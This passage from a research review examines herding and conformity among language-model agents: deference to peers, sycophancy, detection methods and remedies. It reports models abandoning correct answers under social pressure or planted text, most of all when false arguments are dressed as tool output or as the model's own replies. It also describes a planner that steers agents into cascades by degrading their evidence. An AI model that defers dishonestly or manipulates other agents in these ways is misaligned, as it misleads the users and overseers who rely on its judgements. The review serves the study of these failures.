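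Cho and colleagues interpret this as a gap between the model's confidence in itself and its confidence in the peer. But they measure confidence in the peer by the probability the model gave the peer's option before hearing from anyone, which measures how plausible the option seemed. Changing the description of the peer tests trust more directly, and this had a smaller effect. The model switched 51 per cent of the time for a peer with a graduate degree and 46 per cent for one with a high school diploma.

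Under Bayes' rule, a model should defer more readily to a peer's answer if it already finds that answer plausible. Suppose a peer gets 60 per cent of four-option questions right and otherwise picks each wrong option equally often. When the peer names option B, the odds of B against A rise by a factor of 0.6/(0.4/3), or 4.5. A model that had given A 50 per cent and B 30 per cent should switch to B, because the odds rise from 0.6 to 2.7. If it had given A 95 per cent and B 2 per cent, it should stay with A, because the odds reach only about 0.09.

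The format of the peers' answers also affected how often the model switched, in ways that are harder to justify. Cho and colleagues added more peers and presented their answers as totals, percentages, lists of names, separate statements, or statements with reasons. On factual questions, reasons raised the rate of switching from about 22 to 30 per cent, but they also made the model less sensitive to how many peers were on each side. The correlation between switching and the margin by which agreeing peers outnumbered disagreeing ones was −0.37 with percentages and −0.07 with reasons. The model also switched more often when the prompt listed the disagreeing peers first, although the order contained no information.

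More herding sometimes helped the group. When five agents saw answers from highly educated peers, with reasons included and disagreeing answers shown first, all five reached the right answer on 29 per cent of difficult questions, compared with 18 per cent when the format varied at random. The reasons probably gave the agents useful information that an answer letter alone did not. Telling the agents to be "agreeable" or "stubborn" made almost no difference on these questions.

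Later work confirms that uncertainty matters but suggests it explains only part of the deference. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked seven models each question 50 or 100 times to see how consistently they answered. A user then suggested a new option, which was always wrong. On economics questions, the models accepted it an average of 10.1 per cent of the time if they had always given the same answer, and 37.6 per cent if their answers had varied. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 5.5 and 21.9 per cent. On the other three sets of questions, the average acceptance rate was between 10.6 and 13.7 percentage points higher when the models' answers had varied.

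But the models answered many questions consistently, so much of the switching still happened on those questions. Leaving out the questions with varied answers lowered the average switching rate by only two to three points on each set. Guo and colleagues call the remaining switches "pure sycophancy" and attribute them to training. However, they tested only fully trained models, and a model that always gives the same answer may still have good reason to defer.

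Strong pressure can make even a very confident model change its answer. In Hu and Qu's experiments, small models read a wrong answer six times, attributed to no one, and then abandoned more than half of the correct answers to which they had assigned a probability above 0.99. Initial confidence predicted which answers would change only slightly better than chance. The models were also confident after switching, giving their new, wrong answers an average probability of 0.92.

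### Evidence or copied text?

Repeated text can sway models even when it isn't attributed to a speaker. They may be treating any stated answer as evidence, or just copying it. Hu and Qu found that rewording each repetition hardly changed the effect, so it doesn't depend on identical text. Repeating the right answer also corrected 63 per cent of wrong answers. When the text named an option E that didn't exist, only 15 per cent of correct answers changed, about as many as after six neutral reminders to review the question.

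This last result shows that irrelevant text isn't enough to change an answer, but it doesn't rule out mechanical copying. The researchers compared only the probabilities of options that existed, so their method could not have recorded an answer of E even if the models would have copied the letter.

Models deferred more when a wrong answer seemed to come from a better source, which gives some support to the evidence explanation. They changed 80 per cent of their correct answers when the wrong answer appeared in a retrieved reference, 75 per cent when it appeared on an unknown webpage and 68 per cent when it appeared in a corrupted log. However, they still gave far too much weight to the corrupted log.

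Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, gave Llama 3.1 8B questions it could answer correctly on its own, along with arguments from three other models for the same wrong answer. They varied whether the arguments appeared in the user's message, as the model's own earlier replies, or as the output of a software tool. The table gives the share of correct answers the model abandoned.

| Where the arguments appeared | Persuasive arguments | Deliberately weak arguments |
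|---|---|---|
| User's message | 75.8% | 30.3% |
| Model's own earlier replies | 97.8% | 93.0% |
| Output of a tool | 98.0% | 99.8% |

The model seems to have weighed the arguments when they came from peers in the user's message, but it accepted almost anything that looked like a tool's output or its own work. That might be reasonable if tools are usually reliable, but it fails badly here. A separate test is harder to explain as careful use of evidence. When the arguments came from three unnamed "perspectives", the model abandoned 36 per cent of its correct answers. Adding a sentence saying that all three agreed raised this to 81 per cent, although their agreement was already apparent.

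How a source is labelled can also affect how much a model defers to it. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) reports that models gave more weight to beliefs attributed to human experts than to those attributed to other language models. Zhong and colleagues found no difference between human and AI advisers, perhaps because their prompts stated how often each adviser was right. Without that information, a model may use the label to estimate reliability.

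### Does training to please users cause deference?

Developers train a base model to predict text, fine-tune it on examples of good replies, and then use preference training to reward replies that people prefer. People often like to hear that they are right, so preference training can teach a model sycophancy, or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy. Bajaj and Tiganj suggest that this learned deference might extend to other people mentioned in a prompt.

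If preference training were the main cause, base models should defer less than finished ones. Kumarappan and Mujoo compared the two in four model families, using questions that both versions could answer alone. Under three kinds of pressure, the base model deferred at least as often as the finished one in 10 of 12 comparisons. When wrong answers were presented as the model's own earlier replies, the base version of Qwen abandoned 92 per cent of its correct answers, compared with 38 per cent for the finished version.

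Deference therefore doesn't require preference training, and later training as a whole often reduced it. The comparison can't separate the effects of preference training from those of the fine-tuning before it, so one stage might have increased deference while the other reduced it by more. The base and finished models may also have given the same answers for different reasons. A base model predicts how a document will continue, so if three participants in the document have chosen A, it may well complete "The correct answer is" with A. A finished model could give the same answer because it has learned to be agreeable.

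Developers can also use training to change how much a model defers. *Fin-Bias* (2026) trained a model to prefer investment recommendations based on a company's finances over ones that followed analysts' opinions. This reduced the model's herding and made its predictions more accurate. Preference training can therefore increase or reduce deference, depending on which answers it rewards.

Some agreement between models exists before preference training and involves no deference. *The One-Word Census* (2026) compared the one-word answers of 105 models to 96 prompts, then examined several models with published versions from each stage of training. Among the most popular answers, the base models already ranked the overall favourite first for 56 to 68 per cent of prompts, compared with 17 per cent by chance. Preference training and reinforcement learning made little difference.

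In the fruit vote that Bito and colleagues used to test for normative influence, four of six models followed the others more often when the ballot was public. Also telling the models that the vote would count towards a performance review increased conformity in five of the six, including GPT-5.1, which had not responded to the public ballot. Neither change gave the models new evidence about the fruit, so such evidence can't explain the increases. The models may have learned to respond to social stakes from human writing, from preference training or from both, and only a comparison with base models could show which.

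### What happens inside the model?

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each passing an updated internal state to the next. Kumarappan and Mujoo ran Llama 3.1 8B on the same question with and without the peers' wrong answers. They then repeated the run that included the wrong answers, each time replacing the internal state at one layer with the state from the run without them and letting the model finish.

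Replacing the state at layers 10 to 12 of 32 had no effect. Replacing it at layer 18 or later restored about 97 per cent of the correct answer's lost probability, so the wrong answers must have changed the state by then. Most of their effect passed through attention, the part of a model that brings in information from elsewhere in the text. A similarly sized Mistral model showed the same pattern.

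The researchers also divided the internal state into thousands of features, patterns of activity that tend to respond to a particular kind of text. Restoring the features that the peers' answers had weakened lowered the probability of the wrong answer by 15.6 percentage points, while resetting the features that those answers had strengthened lowered it by only 2.3. Kumarappan and Mujoo conclude that pressure mainly suppresses normal reasoning rather than activating a special mechanism for sycophancy. But resetting both kinds of feature raised the probability of the right answer by just 3.5 points. Most of the probability removed from the wrong answer went to other wrong answers, so these features explain only part of the peers' effect.

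Because these experiments change the model's internal state, they provide better evidence about cause than correlations do. They show where the peers' answers take effect, but not why the model gives them so much weight. Attention would also have to carry information from any other part of the prompt, including a useful document. To link the middle layers to social pressure, researchers would need to show that the model processes ordinary evidence differently.

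Bito and colleagues looked for such a difference in Llama 3.1 70B. They compared the change in the model's internal state when the ballot became public with the change when the other voters had seen the room. The two changes pointed in different directions up to about layer 25 and became much more alike in the last five layers, where the model was preparing its vote. This is consistent with separate mechanisms for normative and informational influence. But one prompt had sentences about ballots and the other had sentences about lighting, and this alone could produce different activity.

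### Do more capable models defer less?

In the song experiment, Hashemi and colleagues ranked 13 models by a combined score on tests of coding, science and other skills. When songs appeared in order of popularity, more capable models departed less from their independent choices, with a rank correlation of −0.85. When the order was random, the correlation was −0.55, which could be due to chance.

Three other sets of experiments seem to show a less favourable effect of capability, but each measures something besides deference.

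| Experiment | Result for more capable models | What else could affect the result |
|---|---|---|
| Songs | Popularity counts changed choices less | How strong the model's own preferences are |
| Credit chains | Agents agreed more and corrected fewer errors | Copies of a model reaching the same verdict alone |
| Choosing letters | Larger groups stayed unanimous | How accurately the model reads a long list |
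| Passing on drafts | Better senders made fewer errors but still displaced correct answers | How often the draft is wrong |

Bajaj and colleagues report that, in the credit chains, agents running on a 3-billion-parameter model agreed about 90 per cent of the time and corrected 20 per cent of errors, while much larger models almost always agreed and corrected almost nothing. They conclude that larger models strengthen cascades. But copies of a more consistent model would also agree more often if they worked separately.

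Changing the agents' order moved the approval rate much further with the small Llama model than with the large one, which suggests the opposite conclusion. This measure isn't perfect either, since the small model may have responded more strongly to whichever role made the final decision.

The experiments with letters depend on a different ability. In the study by De Marzo and colleagues, an agent had to work out which of two letters was more common in a list of all the others' choices. A model that loses track of a long list will follow the majority less reliably, even if it is just as willing to follow. This is plausible because Cho and colleagues found that, on questions of opinion, GPT-4o mini followed the balance of views more closely when it saw totals or percentages than when it had to read through names. In the song experiment, all the agents saw the totals, so better counting would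 not have made capable models follow the crowd more.

Whether the model has a preference of its own may explain the conflict better than whether the task has a right answer, since neither songs nor letters have one. An agent that likes one song's lyrics has a reason to resist a high count for another, but it has no such reason when choosing between the letters k and z. More capable models could then follow a majority more reliably on letters and resist it more on songs. Nobody has yet tested this by giving the same models both tasks and measuring how strong their preferences are.

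Differences between generations of models probably contribute too. The letter and credit experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, while the song experiment included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the pattern also varies within a generation. Hu and Qu found that larger models in the Qwen2.5 family gave way more often, although the largest had only 7 billion parameters. Cho and colleagues found that when a peer named a model's second choice, GPT-4.1 nano switched 47 per cent of the time, GPT-4.1 mini 33 per cent and the full GPT-4.1 45 per cent. In the recall chains, Hsu and colleagues found that the one-sided material moved the first agent four times as far with one model as with another.

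Reasoning could account for part of the trend in the song experiment. Under strong influence, models that didn't reason before answering diverged 3.2 times as far as those that did. But the reasoning models were also mostly the more capable ones, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. Switching reasoning on and off in the same model is a better test, and it gives mixed results. Turning reasoning on halved average conformity in the experiments by Soffer et al., but GPT-5.4 gave up correct answers more often when Gong et al. asked it to reason about a colleague's draft. Reasoning also doesn't make a model ignore the crowd, since DeepSeek-R1 mentioned popularity in every record of its reasoning in the song experiment.

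Conformity rates also come from different questions for each model, because each rate includes only questions the model answers correctly on its own. A more capable model's set includes harder questions, on which it may be less certain, so comparing the rates can understate how much less it conforms than a weaker model on the questions both can answer.

In the experiments with drafts, a sender's capability affects both how often it makes mistakes and how persuasive those mistakes are. Suppose one sender is wrong on 40 per cent of the questions a receiver could answer correctly alone, and the receiver adopts 20 per cent of those errors. The receiver then loses 8 per cent of its correct answers. If a better sender is wrong on only 10 per cent of those questions, the loss falls to 3 per cent even if the receiver adopts 30 per cent of the errors.

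## Can herding be detected among deployed agents?

Suppose a bank finds that any two of its loan agents give the same verdict on 80 per cent of applications. The bank usually can't tell from the verdicts alone whether the agents are following one another or agree only because they read the same credit report or run on the same language model.

### The reflection problem

The economist Charles Manski showed how little such records can reveal. In *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1991), he asked when a researcher can infer from behaviour alone that a group's average behaviour influences its members. The average is made up of the members' own behaviour, so the two move together whether or not there is any influence. Manski called this the reflection problem because the average reflects the behaviour of the individuals in the group.

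In the simplest version, an agent's expected action y depends on its evidence z and the group's average action m:

y = βm + γz.

Here β is the strength of the group's influence and γ is the effect of the evidence. If everyone in the group has the same evidence, everyone's expected action equals the average, so y = m = γz/(1 − β). An observer can then estimate only the ratio γ/(1 − β) from the records, and many combinations of β and γ give the same ratio.

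Suppose the loan agents all score each applicant's risk from the same credit report, which lists missed payments. Independent agents might add two points for each missed payment (β = 0, γ = 2). Influenced agents might add one point for each missed payment plus half the group's average score (β = 0.5, γ = 1). For an applicant with three missed payments, the independent agents give a score of 6. The influenced agents also give 6, with three points from the report and three from the group. With five missed payments, both give 10. The bank couldn't tell the two kinds of agents apart by collecting more applications, but it could by hiding the agents' scores from one another. The influenced agents would then give the first applicant a 3, while the independent agents would still give a 6.

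Records can be enough to detect herding if agents in the same group have partly different evidence. Suppose a group's average score for an applicant rises by two points when its agents see one more missed payment on average. If the agents are independent, one that sees an extra missed payment will also score the applicant two points higher than its colleagues do. A smaller difference, such as one point, shows that the agents are influencing each other.

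This comparison fails if the group shares something nobody recorded, such as a news story or a quirk of the model. The researcher must also know who could influence whom, which Manski showed can't be inferred from behaviour. This is easier with AI agents, because their operators can log which verdicts entered each agent's context.

### Tests that separate the causes

An operator that controls what its agents see can run four kinds of test.

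| Test | Sign of influence | Records to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Hide earlier choices from some agents at random | Agents that see the choices match them more often | Which agents saw them, how the operator assigned them, and every choice |
| Run an independent baseline | The group agrees more than the same agents do separately | Each agent's evidence, model, instructions and separate answer |
| Change the order of agents | The outcome depends on who acts first | The order, the time of each choice and what was visible then |
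| Replay one agent with an altered history | Its answer changes with the earlier choices | Its full context, model version, settings, and the results of any searches or tools |

If two loan agents agree on 80 per cent of applications when they can see earlier verdicts and 70 per cent when they can't, influence accounts for only ten percentage points of their agreement. Hiding earlier verdicts at random lets both conditions run at the same time, so a change in the applications can't explain the difference. Changing the order in which agents decide is less conclusive when it has no effect, because agents that would all reach the same verdict alone will reach it in any order, even if they also copy one another.

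An agent's decision can be replayed, which is rarely possible with people because they remember the first attempt. The bank could rerun its fifth agent, changing two earlier approvals to rejections and keeping everything else the same. It would need to run both versions many times, because a model's answers vary by chance. It could also keep the earlier verdicts and reverse the agent's private evidence. If the agent gives the same verdict either way, it is in an information cascade. A replay measures only one agent's response, and it becomes impossible if the provider withdraws that version of the model.

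*Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations* (2026) combines an independent baseline with random assignment. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol chose which of 114 economics articles to read in full. Five communities of 100 agents saw how often earlier agents had chosen each article, and five saw no counts. Agents chose 14.3 articles on average with the counts and 17.3 without them. The counts therefore affected behaviour, but choosing fewer articles is not in itself herding. In twenty further communities, the researchers gave randomly chosen articles an early lead, so that an article's quality couldn't explain any later advantage. Hashemi and colleagues used parallel worlds for a similar purpose in their study of songs.

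### Measuring herds in trading records

Researchers who study real markets can seldom hide trades from traders, so they usually measure how one-sided the trading is. Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny (1992), in *The impact of institutional trading on stock prices*, introduced the standard measure. If B fund managers increase their holdings of a stock in one quarter and S managers reduce theirs, the measure is

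H = |B/(B + S) − p| − AF.

The term p is the share of purchases among all the managers' trades that quarter, across all stocks. Subtracting it accounts for periods when managers are buying more of everything. Even if managers act independently, chance will make trading in some stocks look one-sided, so the measure also subtracts an adjustment factor, AF, which is the average gap that chance would produce.

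Suppose ten trading agents are active in a stock, eight of them buy, and half of all trades that quarter are purchases. The gap between the two shares is |0.8 − 0.5| = 0.3. Ten independent traders who each buy with probability 0.5 would produce an average gap of 0.123, so H is 0.177. If five had bought and five had sold, H would be −0.123. Independent traders can produce either value by chance, so a single H is weak evidence of herding. Researchers therefore average H over many stocks and quarters, and the expected average is zero if traders act independently.

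Lakonishok and colleagues applied the measure to 341 managers of American pension funds between 1985 and 1989. The mean was 0.027 and the median 0.001. If purchases and sales were equally common overall, this mean would imply that 52.7 per cent of managers traded the average stock in the same direction. The mean was higher for the smallest companies (0.061) than for the largest (0.016).

The measure can't separate influence from a common signal. In the example, all eight buyers may have read the same analyst's recommendation, or two may have bought first and the other six copied them. In both cases B is 8, S is 2 and H is 0.177, because the formula doesn't include what traders knew or who traded first. Lakonishok and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their results. Managers may have watched one another more closely when trading small companies, about which there is less public information,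 or they may have reacted alike to the same news, which the paper calls "unintentional herding".

The measure can also miss uniform behaviour. If a shared model led every agent to buy every stock, p would be 1 and H would be zero. *Measuring Mutual Fund Herding* (2012) also says that the measure is a valid test of whether herding exists but can give a biased estimate of how much there is. An operator could make better use of the measure by comparing H when agents can see each other's trades with H when they can't.

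### Copying on a public wiki

There is little field evidence on AI agents. The main studies don't record what private evidence each agent held, so they can't show that an agent set its own evidence aside. At best, they show whether agents' choices followed what the agents could see.

The most informative record comes from May and June 2026, when AI agents taking timed tests in OpenAI's evaluation system left notes for one another on small public wikis. The agents kept no memory after a test, so information could pass from one group to the next only through the wiki pages. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) analyses 5,929 edits made under 1,201 self-chosen names and reconstructs what each agent could have seen before it wrote.

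The agents chose each option at about the rate it appeared among the recent choices in view. When a fifth of the latest thirty names contained "Scout", about a fifth of newcomers used it too. When a page accounted for a fifth of the last hundred edits, it attracted about a fifth of the agents joining an existing page. Recent activity mattered more than total popularity. Among pages with similar numbers of earlier writers, one with ten recent edits was about eight times as likely to attract an agent as one with a single recent edit. The number of earlier writers made little difference among pages with similar recent activity.

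A shared model could explain why many agents called themselves "Agent" or "Research", but it doesn't easily explain why "Watcher" was common on 17 June and "Scout" on 20 June. It also doesn't explain why wording differed from page to page. De Marzo and colleagues examined 17 pairs of competing forms, such as "R4" and "#4" for the fourth question of a test. In 348 cases, the form that was more common on the page was less common in recent edits, and agents used the page's form in 72 per cent of them. The page didn't fully override the model's own habits. Agents that had seen only "confirmed" on a page still wrote "CONFIRMED" 14 per cent of the time, and those that had seen only "#4" wrote "R4" 5 per cent of the time.

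Nobody assigned agents to pages at random or logged what they read. The evidence of copying is weakest for the choice of page, because agents with the same task often arrived at about the same time and would have made the page they needed busy even if none had followed the others. De Marzo and colleagues reproduced the number of agents on each page by simulating agents that picked at random from recent edits, but agents searching for the right page might produce a similar pattern. The names are better evidence, since nothing in the test told agents what to call themselves. The copying was partly useful, because a common vocabulary made the notes easier for newcomers to understand.

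### Votes and comments on Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, provides much more data but less information about what each agent saw. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) collected 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from 184,909 active agents up to October. As on human forums, most posts drew little discussion, a few drew a great deal, and interest faded quickly. A post with twice as many comments had about 73 per cent more upvotes on average, whereas on Reddit, a similar forum for people, it would have roughly twice as many upvotes.

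The study attributes the similarities with human forums to agents following majorities and popular content, but it doesn't test this explanation. Posts differ in quality, and a feed ranked by score shows popular posts to more agents. A few posts could therefore receive most of the attention even if every agent judged what it read independently.

*Let There Be Claws* (2026) found that agents that joined early had more upvotes, which could mean that early popularity attracted further votes. According to the study, early agents could also have more upvotes because they had more time to collect them or because agents with better content joined sooner.

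*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested whether a Moltbook agent's next posts became more like its highly rated posts and less like its poorly rated ones. The change was no larger than with randomly shuffled ratings. Agents' posts also didn't move any closer to a post they had commented on than to a random post from the same day. A strong general pull towards popular content is therefore unlikely, at least in Moltbook's first weeks. Agents might still have followed the score when deciding what to read or upvote, which these tests didn't measure.

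*MoltNet* (2026) found that agents posted more after receiving many upvotes and drifted away from their stated personas. Both this and the previous result can be true, despite seeming to conflict, because feedback may change how much an agent posts without drawing its content towards what was popular.

People may also have influenced much of the activity. Agents on Moltbook normally wake on a schedule, so irregular posting suggests that a person intervened. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) applied this test to 9,838 accounts with at least five posts. Of these, 15.3 per cent looked autonomous, 54.8 per cent looked influenced by people, and the rest were unclear. Four accounts wrote 32 per cent of the comments in the two-week sample. Security researchers found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million registered agents. Some agents may therefore have agreed because one person gave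 them all the same instructions.

### Reviewers, shoppers and investors

Studies have found that AI reviewers can agree without influencing one another. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, examined 75,800 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. A detection program had labelled 21 per cent of the reviews as AI-generated. On a scale where 1 is the greatest possible similarity, AI reviews of different papers had an average similarity of 0.486, compared with 0.467 for other reviews. The difference is small and may reflect phrasing as much as judgement, and errors by the detection program could also have affected it.

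Baumann and colleagues also had AI agents review 60 of the papers. The agents' reviews of the same paper averaged 0.882 in similarity, compared with 0.811 for the conference's own reviews. Their scores correlated at 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human scores. Each agent worked from the paper itself, so their agreement is spurious herding.

Shopping agents may also choose alike without seeing one another's purchases. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) tested them in a mock online store and found that products' market shares depended strongly on which model did the shopping. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) cites early evidence that agents' demand is more uniform than people's and that model updates can shift market shares substantially, but calls the effects on consumer markets underexplored. A sudden rise in a product's sales might therefore come from a model update, even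 if it looks like a fad spreading among shoppers.

The evidence shows that investors use AI, but not that it makes them herd. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) cites a survey in which about 91 per cent of hedge funds used AI tools or planned to, which doesn't show that the funds make the same trades. The paper warns that AI poses a greater risk to the financial system when adoption is high, tools are similar and their effects feed back into the market, but says that AI can improve prices when these conditions are weak.

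Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) used ChatGPT outages to study how much investors rely on it. According to a summary in *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026), trading volume fell markedly during outages, especially for companies with recent news. The outages are useful because they remove the tool at times unrelated to investors' decisions. But a fall in volume doesn't show whether the missing trades would have been on the same side of the market. Researchers could test this by checking whether trading also becomes less one-sided during outages. If it did, ChatGPT would probably be acting as a common signal, but the result wouldn't show that investors were following one another.

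## What keeps agents' judgements independent?

Telling agents to ignore one another's verdicts would keep them from copying mistakes, but it would also keep them from learning of their own. If a bank gave its loan agents this instruction, an agent that had missed a forged bank statement would ignore the colleague who found it. In some groups, the lost corrections could outweigh the protection from wrong verdicts. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes debates among ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B. Agents switched more readily from a wrong answer to a correct majority's answer than from a correct answer to a wrong majority's.

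### Resisting wrong peers and accepting right ones

In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) measured resistance and receptivity in 23 models with publicly available weights. Each model answered alone and then saw four AI assistants agree on a different answer. Resistance is the share of correct answers a model kept when all four assistants were wrong. Receptivity is the share of wrong answers it corrected when all four were right. The table shows how six remedies changed these rates on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

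| Remedy | Resistance | Receptivity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 59.6% |
| One assistant gives a different wrong answer | 76.4% | 55.9% |
| "Focus only on the question" | 80.0% | 53.8% |
| "You are a confident, independent expert" | 79.4% | 50.1% |
| Reconsider the question on its merits | 82.8% | 44.3% |
| Switch only for a specific reason | 79.8% | 48.9% |
| Reason step by step before answering | 77.5% | 61.8% |

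The first five remedies all reduced receptivity. On a graph, their results and the result without a remedy lie close to one descending line, which Hussain and Nielbo call a frontier. The same trade-off appeared within at least 22 of the 23 models on each of three tests, which is stronger evidence for the line than the six averages alone. An instruction can make a model favour its own answer, but it contains no information about which peers are right. Hussain and Nielbo wrote the "specific reason" instruction to avoid this problem, but it had the same drawback.

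Asking the models to reconsider raised resistance by 7.9 points but lowered receptivity by 15.3 points. The instruction therefore improves accuracy only if the model is right and its peers are wrong at least about twice as often as the reverse. If a model is right 70 per cent of the time and its errors are unrelated to its peers', the instruction helps only when the peers' unanimous answers are right less than about 55 per cent of the time.

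Reasoning avoided the trade-off between resistance and receptivity only on questions that the models could work out for themselves. In subjects such as mathematics and physics, it raised resistance from 70.7 to 77.9 per cent and receptivity from 62.9 to 72.5 per cent. In subjects that depend on recall, it changed neither significantly. On graduate-level science questions, which the models rarely solved alone, it raised resistance but lowered receptivity, as the other remedies did. The researchers sorted the subjects into reasoning and recall after seeing the overall pattern, which weakens the result, but a rater who knew nothing about the study sorted 56 of the 57 subjects the same way.

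Reasoning seems to help by giving an agent a check that doesn't depend on its peers. For example, an AI agent reviewing a loan application could recalculate the applicant's debts from the bank statements. Hussain and Nielbo expect search and other tools to work better than reasoning, but didn't test them.

A dissenter helps if it is right. With three wrong assistants and one correct one, the models switched to the wrong majority's answer on 15.3 per cent of the questions they had got right, compared with 22.8 per cent when all four assistants were wrong. Part of this drop may come from having one fewer wrong assistant. A dissenter with a different wrong answer did not make the models significantly more or less resistant to the majority, so assigning an agent to disagree regardless of the evidence may achieve little.

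### Making early agents reveal their evidence

A system's designer can also change what agents reveal. *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Bayesian Social Learning Based Interpretable Models* (Jain and Krishnamurthy, 2025) analyses agents with two parts. A language model reduces a text to a few features, and an ordinary program then updates a belief by Bayes' rule and chooses the action with the lowest expected loss.

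They prove that a sequence of these agents enters a cascade in finite time with probability 1 if each sees its predecessors' actions but not their evidence. This resembles the 1992 result for signals with a finite number of values. They add that a cascade still forms if each agent also shares its evidence with a fixed number of agents after it. Older evidence then reaches later agents only through actions, and the public belief eventually outweighs all the evidence an agent can see directly. Sharing recent evidence does delay the cascade. If each loan agent saw its two predecessors' findings as well as its own, with q = 0.7, it would ignore all three only once the public belief passed 0.927, compared with 0.7 if it saw only its own.

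Jain and Krishnamurthy's controller makes early agents report their own observations until the cost of continuing exceeds the expected benefit. It looks for one state of special interest, e₁, which could be that a borrower will default. The controller minimises

J = E[Σ ρ^(k−1) (c(x, u_k) + d·1{x = e₁}) + ρ^(τ−1) (Υ·1{x ≠ e₁} + C/(1 − ρ))],

where the sum covers the agents before τ, the point at which sharing stops. Here c(x, u_k) is the cost of agent k's action when the true state is x. The controller pays d for each agent's delay if the borrower really will default, and Υ for a false alarm if not. C is the lowest expected cost of a single action given the public belief at τ, and dividing it by 1 − ρ covers all later agents, who take the same action. The factor ρ, slightly below 1, gives later costs less weight.

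With two states, agents reveal their observations until the public belief in default rises above a threshold θ, and then stop. Jain and Krishnamurthy prove that a rule of this form is best under four assumptions. One state must be costlier than the other whatever the agent does. Two other conditions on the costs make stopping most attractive when e₁ is likely. Each observation must also be more likely in the state it points to.

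The loan queue doesn't meet the first assumption, because approving is costlier if the borrower defaults and rejecting is costlier if the borrower would have repaid. Jain and Krishnamurthy's simulation doesn't meet it either, because it assigns a cost of one unit to any wrong action. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a threshold is best in either case. The simulation also assumes observations that are right 70 per cent of the time instead of using a language model's reading of real texts. It is unclear from the results how long agents should share, because the paper's text links the lowest cost to stopping early, while the caption to the same results says stopping later reduced the cost.

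Jain and Krishnamurthy propose paying other companies' agents to reveal their evidence. They also suggest using a large, accurate model for the first agents and a cheaper one later, when better evidence is less likely to change the outcome.

### Buying better evidence, or worse

Arghal and colleagues propose a planner that keeps agents learning by paying for more precise private signals. A planner that considers only the current agent buys either a perfect signal or nothing. If a perfect check of a loan application costs a tenth as much as a wrong verdict, this planner buys the check only when the public belief is between 0.1 and 0.9, because outside that range the agent is wrong less than a tenth of the time without it.

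A planner that also values later agents' accuracy keeps buying precision at stronger public beliefs. When the belief is close to even, it buys a perfect signal if it can afford one. When the belief is somewhat stronger, it buys just enough precision for the agent's verdict to depend on its signal. After two approvals in the loan queue, for example, it might raise the third agent's precision from 0.7 to 0.845. An unfavourable finding would then lead to a rejection, which later agents could learn from.

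A planner can use the same power to steer a group. Suppose the planner earns a commission on every approved loan. After one approval, the public belief is 0.7, and an agent with a signal of precision 0.7 would still reject the loan if its signal were bad. By lowering the precision to 0.69, the planner makes the agent approve whatever its signal, which starts a cascade. The planner doesn't have to lie, and every agent knows how precise its signal is.

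In simulations of car buyers, planners that wanted to sell a bad car reduced the buyers' welfare by 40 to 50 per cent, both when mathematically optimal planners faced perfect reasoners and when language models played both roles. The language-model planners deviated from the optimal precision by less than 10 per cent at most levels of public belief. Control over the quality of agents' evidence therefore needs as much oversight as control over their instructions.

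### What should agents see before they answer?

Agents' first judgements remain independent if they all answer before seeing anyone else's work. Kaesberg (2024), in *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*, found that groups made better decisions when every agent drafted its own solution than when they improved a single draft. But answering early doesn't make an agent keep to its answer. In the chain experiments by Gong and colleagues, committing to an answer first didn't protect GPT-4o mini from wrong drafts. To benefit from independent answers, the system has to record them and use them in the final decision.

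Agents could also share evidence without their verdicts, so that everyone would learn of a forged document but not what its finder concluded. Hussain and Nielbo's results bear on this only indirectly. When the four wrong assistants added a one-line reason to their answer, the models gave up 24.9 per cent of their correct answers for it, up from 22.8 per cent, but the share rose in only 14 of the 23 models. The reason was also a vague appeal to "the standard interpretation" and contained no evidence. The reasons in Hsu and colleagues' recall chains were more specific and had more influence than the verdicts, so leaving out the verdict may not remove its effect.

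Hiding how many agents agree can weaken a wrong majority. In Hussain and Nielbo's general-knowledge test, one wrong assistant reversed 11.2 per cent of correct answers, about half as many as four did. On factual questions without answer options, one reversed 42.5 per cent and four reversed 71.0 per cent. But hiding the count discards useful information when the agents have independent evidence. Kaesberg found that changing what agents could see when they voted made little difference, perhaps because they had already discussed the question.

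Identity labels can change how much a majority influences an agent without adding any evidence. In experiments by Soffer and colleagues, models followed a wrong majority 13.3 per cent of the time when its members were unlabelled. The rate was 17.4 per cent when the members were labelled as AI assistants, 16.4 per cent for the model's own family, 11.8 per cent for humans and 6.9 per cent for GPT models. Hiding identities would therefore prevent favouritism towards similar agents, but it could make models follow outsiders' errors more often. A label is still useful if it accurately indicates how reliable a peer is.

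### Who reads whom, and who decides?

Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, varied both the links between agents and the weight each gave its own view. Seven agents judged 448 claims that professional fact-checkers had rated true or false. In each round, agent i gave a judgement y, with 0 for true and 1 for false, and a confidence p. A program then combined these with the judgements of its neighbours j:

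s = [αp_i y_i + (1 − α)Σp_j y_j] / [αp_i + (1 − α)Σp_j].

The agent's new judgement was "false" if s was at least 0.5. A self-weight of α = 0.75 most often gave the best accuracy. With six equally confident neighbours, the agent's own view then has a third of the total weight, so at least five of the six must disagree to change it.

With this self-weight, groups of GPT-4o agents were right 79 per cent of the time when each agent read two neighbours and 85 per cent when each read all the others. The fully connected groups also agreed sooner, after 3.4 rounds instead of 5.1. Han and colleagues report only that the standard errors are below 0.09, so the difference in accuracy may be due to chance. More links and lower self-weights also led to more wrong decisions held with high confidence.

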